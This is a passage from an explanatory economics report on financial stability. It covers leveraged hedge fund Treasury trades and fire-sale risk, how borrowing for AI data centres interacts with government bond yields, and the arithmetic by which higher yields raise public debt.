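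The fund could lose money if borrowing became more expensive, because its income is fixed for 90 days but the rate on its loan can change every day. It breaks even at a repo rate of 4.8 percent. If the rate jumps from 4.5 to 5.5 percent at the start of the trade and stays there, the fund pays $13.75 million in interest to earn $12 million.

The IMF's staff tested this risk in an annex using value at risk, a standard measure that here means the loss the trade should exceed in only 5 percent of weeks. Losses exceeded that level in 10 percent of weeks in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, so the trade was riskier than the model implied, although such losses have since become less frequent. When the staff assumed that the repo rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point every week, the value at risk reached an annualized loss of about 8 percent after eight weeks. The staff scaled up the returns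 to reflect the trade's growth since 2019, so this figure isn't what a typical fund would lose, but it shows how quickly the risk grows when short-term borrowing gets more expensive.

Margin requirements can force a fund to sell bonds even if the repo rate stays the same. When prices swing more, futures exchanges ask for larger deposits. If the exchange raises its requirement from 2 to 3 percent, the fund needs another $10 million. Without spare cash, its $20 million can support only $667 million of futures, so it has to close a third of its position and sell $333 million of bonds.

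The price gap between bonds and futures can also widen. For example, if other funds were selling their bonds in a hurry, the fund's bonds might lose $30 million while its futures gained only $20 million. The next morning, the repo lender would lend only $970 million against the bonds, so the fund would have to repay $30 million of the old loan. Its gain on the futures would cover $20 million of that. If it could find the other $10 million, it could wait for the delivery date and still collect its $1.012 billion. Otherwise, it would have to sell at a loss, even though the trade would have made money if held until delivery.

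Each forced sale widens the gap for the funds that have not yet sold. Their lenders and investors then ask for money back, which leads to more sales. Randall quotes the IMF's warning that the Treasury market is "susceptible to a disorderly unwind".

If every fund in the $1 trillion trade had only the 2 percent margin and no spare cash, a rise in the margin to 3 percent would force sales of about $330 billion. This is an extreme case, since most funds keep some cash in reserve. Sales of that size could be hard to absorb, even though investors trade around $1 trillion of Treasuries on an ordinary day. Ordinary trading has as many willing buyers as sellers, whereas these funds would be selling at almost any price, and the banks and dealers who normally buy from them might not have room for that many bonds.

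Some funds would also sell to keep their borrowing in proportion to their capital, according to the policy brief *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*. A fund that aims to hold bonds worth ten times its capital might start with $100 billion of bonds and $10 billion of capital. If the bonds lose 2 percent, it has $98 billion of bonds and $8 billion of capital. To get back to ten times its capital, it has to sell $18 billion of bonds, even if no lender has made a margin call. A 2 percent fall in price has led it to sell 18 percent of its bonds.

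The damage could reach prime brokers, the large banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. Randall reports that in an ordinary bad month, when hedge fund returns fall by about 2 percentage points, prime brokers' returns fall by 1.4 points. The effect is symmetrical, so prime brokers also gain in good months.

### What happened in earlier sell-offs

The best-known example is from March 2020, when investors around the world sold whatever they could to raise cash at the start of the pandemic. Treasuries normally gain value in a panic, but their prices fell too. Peck writes that hedge funds contributed to the turmoil by exiting their Treasury trades. The Federal Reserve ended it by buying more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks.

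The hedge fund industry disputes that it was to blame. *Hedge funds are not a source of systemic risk*, a paper from the industry's lobby group, MFA, argues that mutual funds, pension funds and foreign governments sold the most. It adds that the bonds hedge funds typically hold for the basis trade gained value compared with other Treasuries, which would be odd if the funds had been selling them heavily. In the British market, hedge funds bought more than they sold.

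MFA is probably right that other investors started the panic and sold more. But hedge funds don't need to be the largest sellers to make a sell-off worse, particularly if they sell when dealers have little room to buy more bonds. Because the Federal Reserve rescued the market, the figures also can't show what the funds would have done if repo had stayed expensive for another month. And hedge funds held a much smaller share of Treasuries in 2022 than they do now, so their selling could do more damage next time.

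Pension funds can be forced to sell too. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and 30-year yields rose by more than a percentage point within days. Many British pension funds had used repo and similar borrowing to increase their exposure to long bonds. As prices fell, they had to raise cash by selling the same bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to break this cycle.

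In a more recent case, a forced sale of shares did not lead to a crisis. When AI shares fell in July 2026, Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to buy them, took large losses and had to sell to meet demands from its lenders. Peck reports that Citadel, another hedge fund company, bought much of the portfolio at a discount. Bond sales, like share sales, stay orderly as long as somebody with enough money is willing to buy. One rich competitor was enough for a single fund's portfolio, but if many funds had to leave the basis trade at once, the central bank might be the only buyer large enough.

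### Why governments like hedge funds anyway

In normal times, hedge funds make bond markets work better. They buy cheap bonds and sell expensive futures, which keeps the two prices close together. They are also often willing to buy when others want to sell, so other investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. The IMF acknowledges this in its October chapter on hedge funds but warns that regulators can't see enough of the funds' positions to judge the risk, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF calls for closer monitoring as hedge funds expand market footprint*.

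The officials who sell government bonds are more enthusiastic about hedge funds. In June 2026, the heads of the Canadian, German and Italian debt offices said hedge funds were improving liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade bonds without moving the price (*Debt Chiefs Tout Benefits of Hedge Fund Growth in Bond Markets*, 2026). These officials know their markets well, but their job is to borrow cheaply, and more buyers at an auction help them do that today. Central banks and taxpayers would also bear the cost of a disorderly sell-off.

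Hedge funds probably keep government bond yields somewhat lower on most days, but they also create a risk that yields will jump sharply on a few days. Whether this is better than having higher yields all the time depends on how likely such a jump is, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Signs of calm, except in Japan

The IMF found in October that hedge funds had already reduced some of their repo borrowing secured with US and euro area government bonds, without causing obvious stress in repo markets. This is encouraging because it shows that funds can leave these trades in an orderly way even when yields are high. But an orderly exit is easier when funds are not forced to leave, and the IMF thinks the remaining leverage is still large enough to make a disorderly exit possible.

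According to the Bank of Canada's *Non-bank financial intermediaries*, asset managers in Canada also increased their repo borrowing by about 8 percent, or C$22 billion, in twelve months, and hedge funds accounted for most of the increase. Canadian pension funds borrow even more through repo, but for longer periods and with less leverage, so they are less likely to have to sell suddenly.

Liquidity had improved in the euro area and the United Kingdom by October, and was good in the United States. One of the IMF's measures of liquidity is how far the yields of individual bonds stray from a smooth curve fitted to all of them. Two bonds from the same government that mature a month apart should have nearly the same yield. If they don't, traders can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, which narrows the gap. Large deviations therefore suggest that traders lack the money to do this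 or are unwilling to take the risk.

This measure is less reassuring than it seems, because the traders who close those gaps include hedge funds that trade with borrowed money. The market may therefore look healthiest when these funds are most active, and the measure could worsen very quickly if they had to leave the market.

Japan is the exception, as liquidity there has kept getting worse since the Bank of Japan stopped capping long-term yields in 2024 and began to raise interest rates. Yields have become more volatile, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices has widened, especially for long bonds. Long bonds also lose the most value when yields rise. A 30-year bond that pays 4 percent loses about 15 percent of its value if yields rise from 4 to 5 percent, roughly twice as much as a 10-year bond.

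Trouble in Japan's government bond market, the least liquid of the large ones, could push up yields in other countries because Japanese investors own a lot of foreign bonds. Economists commonly argue that if higher yields in Japan persuade these investors to bring money home, they could sell American and European bonds to do so.

### The cost of a rescue

The BIS was more worried than the IMF when it published its annual report in June. It thought the financial system might be close to a tipping point, according to 财经杂志's *全球金融体系的脆弱性或接近临界点* (2026). Hedge funds have become major holders of government bonds in the largest advanced economies, and they depend on short-term loans. The BIS thinks this has created a new link between governments and the financial system, through which stress can spread quickly across borders and between different kinds of institutions.

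The two institutions largely agree about how the danger works, but the BIS puts more emphasis on the effects of a central bank rescue. It accepts that a central bank sometimes has to step in when a bond market stops working, as in 2020 and 2022. But it argues that if investors come to expect a rescue, they will borrow more, and governments will feel less pressure to reduce their deficits. The BIS therefore wants any support to be temporary and narrowly targeted.

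In April the IMF told central banks to have emergency lending ready in case markets stopped working. Lending to firms that hold good bonds can prevent forced sales without the central bank buying the bonds itself, but it also encourages some extra risk-taking.

Inflation makes it harder for central banks to rescue the bond market than it was in 2020. Buying bonds and cutting interest rates then served the same purpose, which was to support the economy. Central banks are now worried about rising prices, and one that bought large amounts of bonds to calm the market would bring yields down while raising rates to slow the economy. The Bank of England handled this conflict in 2022 by promising to buy for only 13 working days and selling the bonds within months. This worked because the trouble was confined to one group of investors and the government soon withdrew most of the tax cuts. If yields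 jumped because investors had lost confidence in public finances more generally, a central bank would find it much harder to say when its purchases would end.

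## How bond yields and AI finance act on each other

A rise in government bond yields can hurt AI companies even if the bond market keeps working normally. Vamvakidis and Wu explicitly describe one link, the discount rate. Investors who can earn more on government bonds want a higher return on shares too.

### A higher discount rate

Take again the company that will earn $100 billion next year. It is worth $3.3 trillion when investors want a return of 8 percent and expect profits to grow by 5 percent a year. If government bond yields rise by one percentage point and investors now want 9 percent, the company's value is

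$100 billion / (0.09 − 0.05) = $2.5 trillion

The company has lost 25 percent of its value. A company with the same profit next year but growth of only 2 percent would lose about 14 percent, falling from $1.67 trillion to $1.43 trillion.

The fast-growing company loses more because more of its profits lie far in the future, and the discount rate applies to every year of waiting. Raising the rate from 8 to 9 percent cuts today's value of $100 due in one year by 1 percent, from $92.60 to $91.70. The same rise cuts the value of $100 due in 30 years by 24 percent, from $9.90 to $7.50. Before the rise in yields, profits more than ten years away made up 75 percent of the fast-growing company's value and 56 percent of the slower one's.

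These losses assume that the rise in the discount rate is permanent. If investors require a 9 percent return for two years and 8 percent after that, the fast-growing company loses less than 2 percent of its value. If they require 9 percent for ten years, it loses about 8 percent. A war that raises interest rates for a year or two should therefore lower AI share prices only slightly through the discount rate, but a lasting rise caused by government debt could lower them a lot.

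The formula also leaves out why yields rise. Sometimes they rise because investors expect the economy to grow faster. If the same good news raises the company's expected profit growth from 5 to 6 percent, the company is still worth $3.3 trillion at a discount rate of 9 percent. Something like this seems to have happened in the first half of 2026. In June, BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) described an AI boom that had already driven share prices to records and was now helping to push up long-term yields.

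Yields that rise because central banks are fighting inflation bring no such compensation. In October, a single US inflation report sent American and Asian shares down sharply, according to Yicai's *专访IMF全球市场分析部助理主管* (2026), an interview with the IMF's Jason Wu. Wu said higher energy prices explained over half of the rise in yields since the war began. Most of this year's rise should therefore weigh on AI shares, although the effect will be small if energy prices settle soon.

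### Costlier data centres

Higher yields also make data centres more expensive to build, because a company that borrows for several years pays roughly the government bond yield for that period plus a spread that compensates lenders for the risk of default. This explanation comes from standard economics, as the IMF's October summaries concentrate on asset prices.

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for a data centre. It spends $6 billion on chips that last five years and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20, with a separate loan for each group, repaid in equal yearly instalments over the life of the assets. If the government yield is 4 percent and the spread is 1.5 percentage points, the developer pays 5.5 percent interest and its instalments total $1.74 billion a year. If the government yield rises to 5 percent and the spread to 2 points, it pays 7 percent and the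 instalments total $1.84 billion. If the data centre brings in $1.8 billion a year after running costs, the developer makes $60 million a year at 5.5 percent interest but loses $40 million a year at 7 percent, so it would not build at the higher rate.

The interest rate in this example has risen by more than a quarter, but the instalments have risen by only 6 percent. Chips wear out quickly, so loans for them are short and most of each instalment repays principal rather than interest. Higher yields would stop barely profitable projects, but a drop in the expected demand for AI would stop many more.

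Lenders still offer the strongest companies good terms. Alphabet sold a £1 billion 100-year bond this year, the first from a technology company since 1997. It pays 1.2 percentage points more than British government bonds, and investors ordered £9.5 billion of it, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). Lenders are warier of Oracle, which has more debt for its size. BNN Bloomberg reported in June that the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had risen within a year from about 0.3 percent of the amount insured to 1.5 percent.

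Spreads have widened for other hyperscalers too, mainly on their longest bonds. Lotfi Karoui of PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, attributes this to how many of these they sell. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, he calculates that hyperscalers accounted for 13 percent of the 10-year dollar bonds that investment-grade companies sold between January and late May 2026, but more than 30 percent of the 30-year bonds. A PIMCO comparison that Advisor Perspectives (2026) published in August supports him, finding that hyperscalers' dollar bonds were more volatile than the same companies' euro bonds. A company is about equally likely to default on either, so the difference probably comes from the much larger supply of dollar bonds.

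Most hyperscalers will not have to refinance much of this debt soon. The dollar bonds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold in the first three quarters of 2026 mature after 16.5 years on average, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). Smaller firms with shorter loans are more exposed to rising yields. A neocloud that replaced a $5 billion loan at 7 percent interest with one at 9 percent would pay another $100 million a year.

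### Bonds as security for loans

Vamvakidis and Wu also mention that rising yields can act much faster through collateral. Investors pledge government bonds as security for loans and other contracts, and those bonds lose value when yields rise.

Suppose an investment fund has borrowed $950 million against $1 billion of 10-year government bonds, and the lender caps the loan at 95 percent of the bonds' value. If yields rise from 4 to 5 percent, the bonds' value falls to $923 million and the cap falls to $877 million. The fund must then come up with $73 million in cash at once, and if it has no cash to spare, it must sell assets.

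An investor forced to raise cash may well sell AI shares, because they are easy to sell quickly and many investors have made large gains on them. The IMF's October summaries do not state this, but its April warning about forced sales of both shares and bonds implies it. The IMF also noted in its April report that popular positions in precious metals had recently collapsed when investors reached margin and risk limits, with much larger price falls than are usual for bonds.

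The October report gives some evidence of how much this could deepen a fall in shares. Randall reports that in periods of stress, the shares hedge funds hold most widely lose 4 percentage points more from peak to trough than the shares they hold least. If shares that few hedge funds owned fell by 30 percent, the popular ones might fall by 34 percent. That difference is noticeable, but it would not turn a mild correction into a crash. However, the figure comes from past episodes, and hedge funds have more borrowed money now.

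### Competition for the same investors

AI companies' borrowing also affects government bond yields. Economists have long worried about "crowding out", in which heavy government borrowing raises interest rates for companies. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, describes the reverse, in which investors buy AI companies' bonds with money that might have gone into Treasuries.

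Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* that insurers and pension funds, which need long bonds to match their promised payments, have been turning to the debt of large technology companies (hyperscalers). A hyperscaler's 30-year bond pays somewhat more than a Treasury bond and seems almost as safe. If an insurer puts its next $1 billion into that bond instead of Treasuries, the US government has to attract another buyer, usually by offering a slightly higher yield.

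The hyperscaler then spends the $1 billion, and whoever receives it can save it again. A chipmaker may put its share into government debt. But companies usually keep spare cash in debt that matures within months, which does little to help a government sell 30-year bonds.

Officials have spoken more directly about this competition for capital than the IMF did in its October report. On 1 September, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, listed AI companies' demand for capital among the causes of rising yields, according to RYT9's *IMF เตือนหนี้พุ่ง-บอนด์ยีลด์สูงในประเทศพัฒนาแล้ว* (2026). Two weeks later, Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that "the competition for capital is real", according to Roytburg's *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (2026).

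### AI debt beside government debt

How much AI bonds matter depends on whether one compares them with all the bonds governments sell or only with those that add to government debt. TwentyFour Asset Management cites forecasts that companies will sell about $400 billion of AI-related and other technology bonds in 2026. That is about 2% of the $18 trillion of bonds that governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect to sell, according to the OECD's *With Pressures Rising in Global Debt Markets*. But most of the $18 trillion replaces old bonds, whose holders get their money back and can lend it again. These governments' total debt grew by about $6 trillion in 2025.

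Long bonds lose more value than shorter ones when yields rise, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds uses up about as much of investors' appetite for interest-rate risk as $2 billion of 10-year bonds. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used this kind of conversion in February in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*. They calculated that the $300 billion of AI-related bonds forecast for 2026 would carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of 10-year bonds. That is about an eighth of the risk in the Treasury's own sales.

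| Comparison | AI-related bonds | Government bonds | AI bonds relative to government bonds | Government figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales, 2026 | $400 billion | $18 trillion | 2% | OECD |
| 2026 AI sales against growth in government debt, 2025 | $400 billion | $6 trillion | 7% | OECD |
| Five hyperscalers' dollar bonds against 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries, January to September 2026 | $160 billion | $800 billion | 20% | Newsroom America |
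| Interest-rate risk, converted into 10-year bonds, 2026 | $360 billion | about $2.9 trillion | 12–13% | De Vere and colleagues |

The 20 percent figure overstates the competition, because the hyperscalers' $160 billion includes some shorter bonds while the Treasury's $800 billion does not. The Dallas economists' comparison is the most useful for understanding long-term yields. BNN Bloomberg reported that by June one of them, Srini Ramaswamy, had raised his estimate to 15 percent.

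Data centre loans can also add interest-rate risk that bond sales figures leave out. Private lenders usually charge a floating rate, which moves with short-term rates. To fix its costs in advance, a data centre developer can use an interest-rate swap, in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. The other party then loses money if rates rise, much as the owner of a long bond does. De Vere and colleagues cite market participants' estimates that such swaps may have added as much interest-rate risk as $50 billion of 10-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

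However, the hyperscalers' long bonds partly offset low sales of such bonds by companies outside the AI boom. Excluding the hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up less than 10 percent of investment-grade dollar issuance by late May, the lowest share in several years by Karoui's calculation.

### How much AI has raised yields

The most direct estimate comes from AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Its economists studied 14 bond issues by five hyperscalers between January 2023 and October 2026. On the days the companies announced them, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.038 percentage points more than on other days, Newsroom America reports. The estimated term premium rose by 0.025 points more, while expected short-term rates hardly differed. This is consistent with investors wanting extra compensation for holding more long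 bonds.

If none of those rises had reversed, the 14 deals together would have added about half a percentage point to the yield. That is probably an overestimate. Banks that arrange a bond sale often sell Treasuries beforehand to protect themselves against a change in yields and buy them back afterwards, so part of the rise may last only a few days. Companies also like to announce bonds when markets are confident, and yields often rise on such days anyway. AMRO's economists point out that the estimate could instead be too low, because investors often expect a large deal and may sell Treasuries before the announcement. With only 14 deals, one or two unusual days could change the average considerably.

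A rough calculation gives a smaller effect. Economists often estimate that US long-term interest rates rise by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points when government debt grows by 1 percent of GDP. If AI bonds have the same effect, $400 billion of them, a little over 1 percent of US GDP, would add 0.03 to 0.05 points a year. Even AMRO's figure with no reversals, which covers almost four years, is only about half of this year's rise in the average G7 yield.

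Karoui goes further and argues that the 2026 rise in Treasury yields had little to do with AI. The 10-year yield rose by 0.51 percentage points between 27 February and 27 May. By his calculation, higher expected short-term rates account for 0.38 points and the term premium for only 0.13. His colleague Marc Seidner took a milder view in October, according to ifeng's *IMF全球金融稳定报告* (2026). He thought that AI companies sold enough long bonds to compete with governments, but that this was not the main reason for higher yields.

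Karoui's split is good evidence against a large effect from the supply of AI bonds, at least until May, but it can't rule out a wider effect from AI investment. Heavy spending on construction, chips and electricity adds to demand in the economy, and the Federal Reserve may keep short-term rates higher in response. The 0.38 points would include that effect as well as the war's. This wider effect would also occur if the hyperscalers paid for everything out of profits, because they could otherwise have paid those profits to shareholders, who would have invested some of the money in bonds.

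Dabla-Norris and Valdes count stronger investment demand among the causes of higher yields. In June BNN Bloomberg quoted estimates that AI companies were investing $750 billion to $850 billion a year. Jonathan Hill of Barclays saw the influence of this investment in real yields, which are yields after expected inflation. Real yields had risen while long-term inflation expectations barely moved, which he thought fitted an investment boom better than an ordinary inflation scare. But large government deficits and a central bank that people trust to control inflation also raise real yields, and nobody has yet separated these causes convincingly.

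### Does the loop correct itself?

If AI investment pushes yields up, and higher yields then lower AI share prices and make data centres less profitable, companies should build and borrow less. That would take some pressure off yields, so the rise would partly correct itself. The IMF's summaries do not include this effect, but standard economics implies it.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports early signs of limits on how far AI borrowing can push up Treasury yields. As the spreads on hyperscalers' bonds widen, the bonds become less like Treasuries and compete with them less directly, and new borrowing costs the companies more. Banks also limit how much they lend to any one customer. They can lend more if they insure part of the loan against default, but the price of that insurance has risen even faster than the spreads.

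Higher yields may do little to slow AI borrowing, however. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) describes the hyperscalers as "price-insensitive borrowers". A company that believes AI will decide its future will not give up a data centre over another percentage point of interest. While that belief lasts, governments and ordinary companies have to do more of the adjusting to higher yields. National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported in August that AI borrowing was still exceeding Wall Street's forecasts, despite the rise in yields.

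An AI slump would ease the upward pressure on bond yields more strongly. Hyperscalers would sell fewer bonds, and demand for equipment and construction workers would fall. Central bank rate cuts would probably have a bigger effect. If investors came to expect short-term rates to be two percentage points lower for the next five years, the average rate they expected over ten years would fall by one point. The 10-year yield would fall by about as much unless the term premium rose. Central banks could cut that far only if inflation were low enough.

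The relief might also come too late for some investors. A fund that has to meet a demand for more collateral may have to sell shares the same day, but AI companies would need months to reduce their borrowing, and some might borrow more at first. Suppose a hyperscaler planned to invest $100 billion in a year, using $80 billion of its own cash flow and $20 billion from new bonds. Its cash flow then drops to $60 billion, but it has already signed contracts for most of the work and can cut only $10 billion of spending. It now has to borrow $30 billion, 50% more than planned, from investors who have just become less willing to lend.

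## How higher yields turn into a public debt problem

A government can't cut its borrowing as easily as a company can by postponing a data centre. Most of the bonds it sells replace old ones, and much of the rest pays for pensions, hospitals and other commitments that don't shrink when interest rates rise. If yields go up, the deficit grows, and the government usually borrows more to cover the extra interest. This adds to its debt, though the debt doesn't necessarily grow faster than the economy.

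### The debt equation

change in debt ratio = (r − g)/(1 + g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

The debt ratio on the right is public debt at the end of the previous year as a percentage of that year's GDP. Here, r is the average interest rate on all the government's debt, old and new, and g is the growth rate of nominal GDP, which includes inflation. The primary deficit is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue, as a percentage of this year's GDP.

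Suppose a government owes $1,000 billion in a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion. It pays 3 percent interest, or $30 billion, and has a primary deficit of $20 billion, so it borrows $50 billion and ends the year owing $1,050 billion. If nominal GDP also grows by 5 percent, to $1,050 billion, the debt ratio stays at 100 percent. With the same growth but an average interest rate of 5 percent, the government would have to eliminate its primary deficit to hold the ratio steady. If the interest rate is higher than nominal growth, it needs a primary surplus. The IMF thinks interest rates on public debt already exceed expected nominal growth in some countries, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026).

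For the world as a whole, growth is still higher than the interest rate. Dabla-Norris and Valdes put the global primary deficit at about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026 and estimate that a deficit of about 2.6 percent would hold the debt ratio steady. In April the IMF projected a ratio of 95.3 percent for 2026. With a ratio of 95 percent, an interest rate of 3.1 percent and nominal growth of 6 percent reproduce the 2.6 percent:

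(0.031 − 0.06)/1.06 × 95 ≈ −2.6

These two rates are chosen to fit, although 3.1 percent is close to the average rate governments pay. Growth lowers the debt ratio by 2.6 points and the primary deficit raises it by 3.3, so the ratio rises by about 0.7 points over the year.

As an illustration, suppose governments had to pay one percentage point more on all their debt:

(0.041 − 0.06)/1.06 × 95 ≈ −1.7

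The primary deficit that holds the debt-to-GDP ratio steady is now only 1.7 percent of GDP. To reach it, governments would have to cut their primary deficits by 1.6 percent of GDP instead of 0.7 percent. Valdes told Xinhua that higher interest rates require "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt".

Slower growth has almost the same effect. If the interest rate stays at 3.1 percent but nominal growth drops from 6 to 5 percent, the deficit that holds the debt ratio steady also falls to about 1.7 percent. Inflation is helping governments in 2026 because it raises nominal GDP immediately, while the interest on most of their old bonds stays the same. This benefit will fade as inflation falls and the old bonds mature. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect governments to need a further adjustment of similar size in later years because debt will keep rising.

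The primary deficit is also much larger than the 2.2 percent the IMF estimated in April, and Valdes said this year's results were worse than the IMF had expected then. He put the cost of shielding people from high energy prices at about half a percent of global GDP, AsiaOne reports, which could explain nearly half of the difference. Some of the rest may come from a change in what the IMF counts, since it would be unusual for the deficit to actually grow by more than 1 percent of world GDP in six months.

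The equation also leaves out debt that governments take on without recording a deficit. For example, a government that has guaranteed a bank's loans has to take over the debt if the bank fails. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor October 2024*, such unidentified debt has added 1.0 to 1.5 percent of GDP a year on average, and up to 7 percentage points after stress in the financial system. Even the average is larger than the 0.7-point gap in the 2026 figures, so closing that gap might not be enough to stop debt from rising.

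### Where debt is growing

In the IMF's main projection, global public debt passes 100 percent of GDP before 2030, but it could rise much faster. In October 2025, the IMF saw a 5 percent risk that debt would reach 124 percent of GDP in 2029 (*Introductory Remarks at the Press Conference*, 2025).

The global average hides large differences between countries. These are the IMF's April projections, in percent of GDP:

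| | Debt, 2026 | Debt, 2031 | Total deficit including interest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 95.3 | 102.3 | 5.2 |
| United States | 125.8 | 142.1 | 7.5 |
| China | 106.9 | 126.8 | 8.2 |
| Japan | 204.4 | 192.8 | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 103.6 | 102.6 | 3.9 |
| Euro area | 87.8 | 89.7 | 3.3 |
| Emerging markets without China | 58.5 | 61.2 | 4.4 |
| Low-income developing countries | 47.2 | 44.0 | 3.5 |

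The United States and China account for most of the increase. The average ratio falls slightly in advanced economies other than the United States. The US figure is higher than the roughly 100 percent of GDP that the federal government owes investors, partly because it covers all levels of government.

Japan's debt ratio falls even though its government runs a deficit. Nominal growth of about 2 percent, which fits the IMF's figures, takes roughly 4 points off a ratio of 206 percent, while the deficit adds only 2. Nominal growth is faster in the US, at nearly 5 percent, and takes 5 to 6 points off the debt ratio, but the deficit adds 7.5, so the ratio rises.

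Japan's position is more fragile than this suggests. One extra percentage point of interest on all its debt would eventually cost the government about 2 percent of GDP a year, as much as its whole deficit in 2026. The government would get part of that money back because it owns large financial assets, but a lasting rise in yields would still affect Japan more than almost any other country.

Interest costs are rising faster than debt. The IMF noted in October 2025 that falling interest rates had offset rising debt between the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, keeping the total interest bill stable. For example, a government pays 2 percent of GDP a year in interest whether it owes 50 percent of GDP at 4 percent or 100 percent at 2 percent. Since 2021, debt and interest rates have both been high, and global interest payments have grown from 2 percent of GDP to nearly 3 percent in four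 years.

Governments paid an average of 2.3 percent interest on their borrowing in 2021, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes report a projection of 3.7 percent for 2031. With debt at 102 percent of GDP, interest at 3.7 percent would come to about 3.8 percent of GDP a year, almost twice the share of GDP spent on interest in 2021.

In the United States, interest payments were about 2.8 percent of GDP before the pandemic. Dabla-Norris and Valdes put them at 5.7 percent in 2031, about as much as the country is likely to spend on Social Security, its public pension system. AsiaOne gives 5.3 percent. At the old average interest rate, the growth in debt that the IMF projected in April would raise payments only to about 3.7 percent of GDP. The rest of the increase comes from the higher interest rate.

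### Why the cost arrives late

Valdes says higher rates are reaching budgets gradually as old debt matures (Curcio 2026, *Beneath the Surface of Resilience, IMF Warns of Rising Debt*).

The delay depends on how quickly the debt matures. Suppose two governments each owe $1,000 billion, and yields on all their bonds rise by one percentage point and stay there. One government refinances a fifth of its debt each year and the other a third. Leaving out any new borrowing, their extra interest is as follows:

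| Year | Refinances a fifth a year | Refinances a third a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 4 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $40 billion |

The government with longer-term debt has five years to raise taxes or cut spending before it pays the full cost of higher yields, compared with three years for the other government, and its economy may grow in the meantime.

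If yields went back down after two years, each government would pay an extra $20 billion in total. The one that refinances a third of its debt each year would pay it within four years, and the other within six. With short-term debt, a government pays for a temporary rise sooner but doesn't pay more. Short-term debt is also usually cheaper, because investors don't ask for a term premium, so a government that expects yields to fall soon has a reason to use it. It becomes a disadvantage if yields stay high, or if investors become reluctant to lend when the government has a lot to refinance.

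Large governments are now closer to the faster case. AsiaOne reports that the share of debt maturing within a year is approaching 30 percent in the G7 countries and Spain. For a country with that share of short-term debt and total debt of 100 percent of GDP, a one-point rise in short-term interest rates would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP within a year. After that, the cost would grow more slowly than in the table, because much of the remaining debt matures many years later. Interest rates on debt of less than a year follow central bank rates more closely than the 10-year yield, so a rise in long-term yields alone would take longer to raise these governments' interest costs.

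In December 2025, BNP Paribas' *Eco Perspectives* noted that the long average maturity of euro area debt was delaying the effect of higher market rates. But average interest costs can keep rising for years after yields stop rising. In 2020 and 2021, many governments sold 10-year bonds that paid 1 percent or less. If a government replaces $100 billion of 1 percent bonds at 5 percent in 2030, its yearly interest on that debt rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, even if yields have not moved since 2026.

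In April the IMF estimated that the US debt ratio reacted more strongly to monetary policy shocks when more of the debt was short-term. These shocks are changes in interest rates that the state of the economy doesn't explain. Researchers use them because central banks often raise rates when the economy is strong and tax revenue is high, which hides the damage in a simple comparison of budgets before and after the increase.

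Dabla-Norris and Valdes report that an October 2026 IMF working paper, *Fiscal-Monetary Interactions: The Role of Debt Maturity*, found that rising central bank rates worsen deficits and debt more when debt is already high. This is partly arithmetic, since the same rise in rates adds more interest to a larger debt. Higher rates also slow the economy, which reduces tax revenue and lowers g in the debt equation. A lower g raises the debt ratio most in countries that already owe a lot.

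### How debt makes yields more sensitive

The IMF also stresses that high debt makes yields more sensitive to news about public finances. When a government that already owes a lot announces a larger deficit, investors may wonder whether it will eventually let inflation reduce the value of its debt, or fail to repay some of it. They then demand higher yields, which increase the deficit further.

This feedback is more dangerous the more strongly yields react to debt. Suppose a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP borrows another 10 percent of GDP. By the usual US estimates, its yields would rise by around 0.3 percentage points. Once it had refinanced all its debt, the higher yields would add about 0.33 percent of GDP to its annual interest bill. If it borrowed to cover this extra interest, its debt would grow by a little over 3 percent of GDP in ten years, which would raise yields by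 only another 0.1 percentage points.

If investors react three times as strongly, yields rise by 0.9 percentage points and the extra interest comes to about 1 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years, this adds about 10 percent of GDP to the debt, as much as the original borrowing. The government would have to raise taxes or cut spending to prevent this, whereas in the first case it could probably tolerate the extra cost.

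The IMF's evidence for a stronger reaction is the growing response of US forward rates to projections of government debt. If a five-year bond yields 4.5 percent and a 10-year bond yields 5 percent, investors who hold the 10-year bond must earn about 5.5 percent a year in the second five years to come out even:

1.05¹⁰/1.045⁵ ≈ 1.055⁵

Economists commonly compare official projections of government debt several years ahead with forward rates for the distant future, which depend much less than current rates on the present state of the economy. A simple comparison of deficits with current rates might suggest that deficits make borrowing cheaper, because a recession usually increases the deficit and lowers interest rates at the same time.

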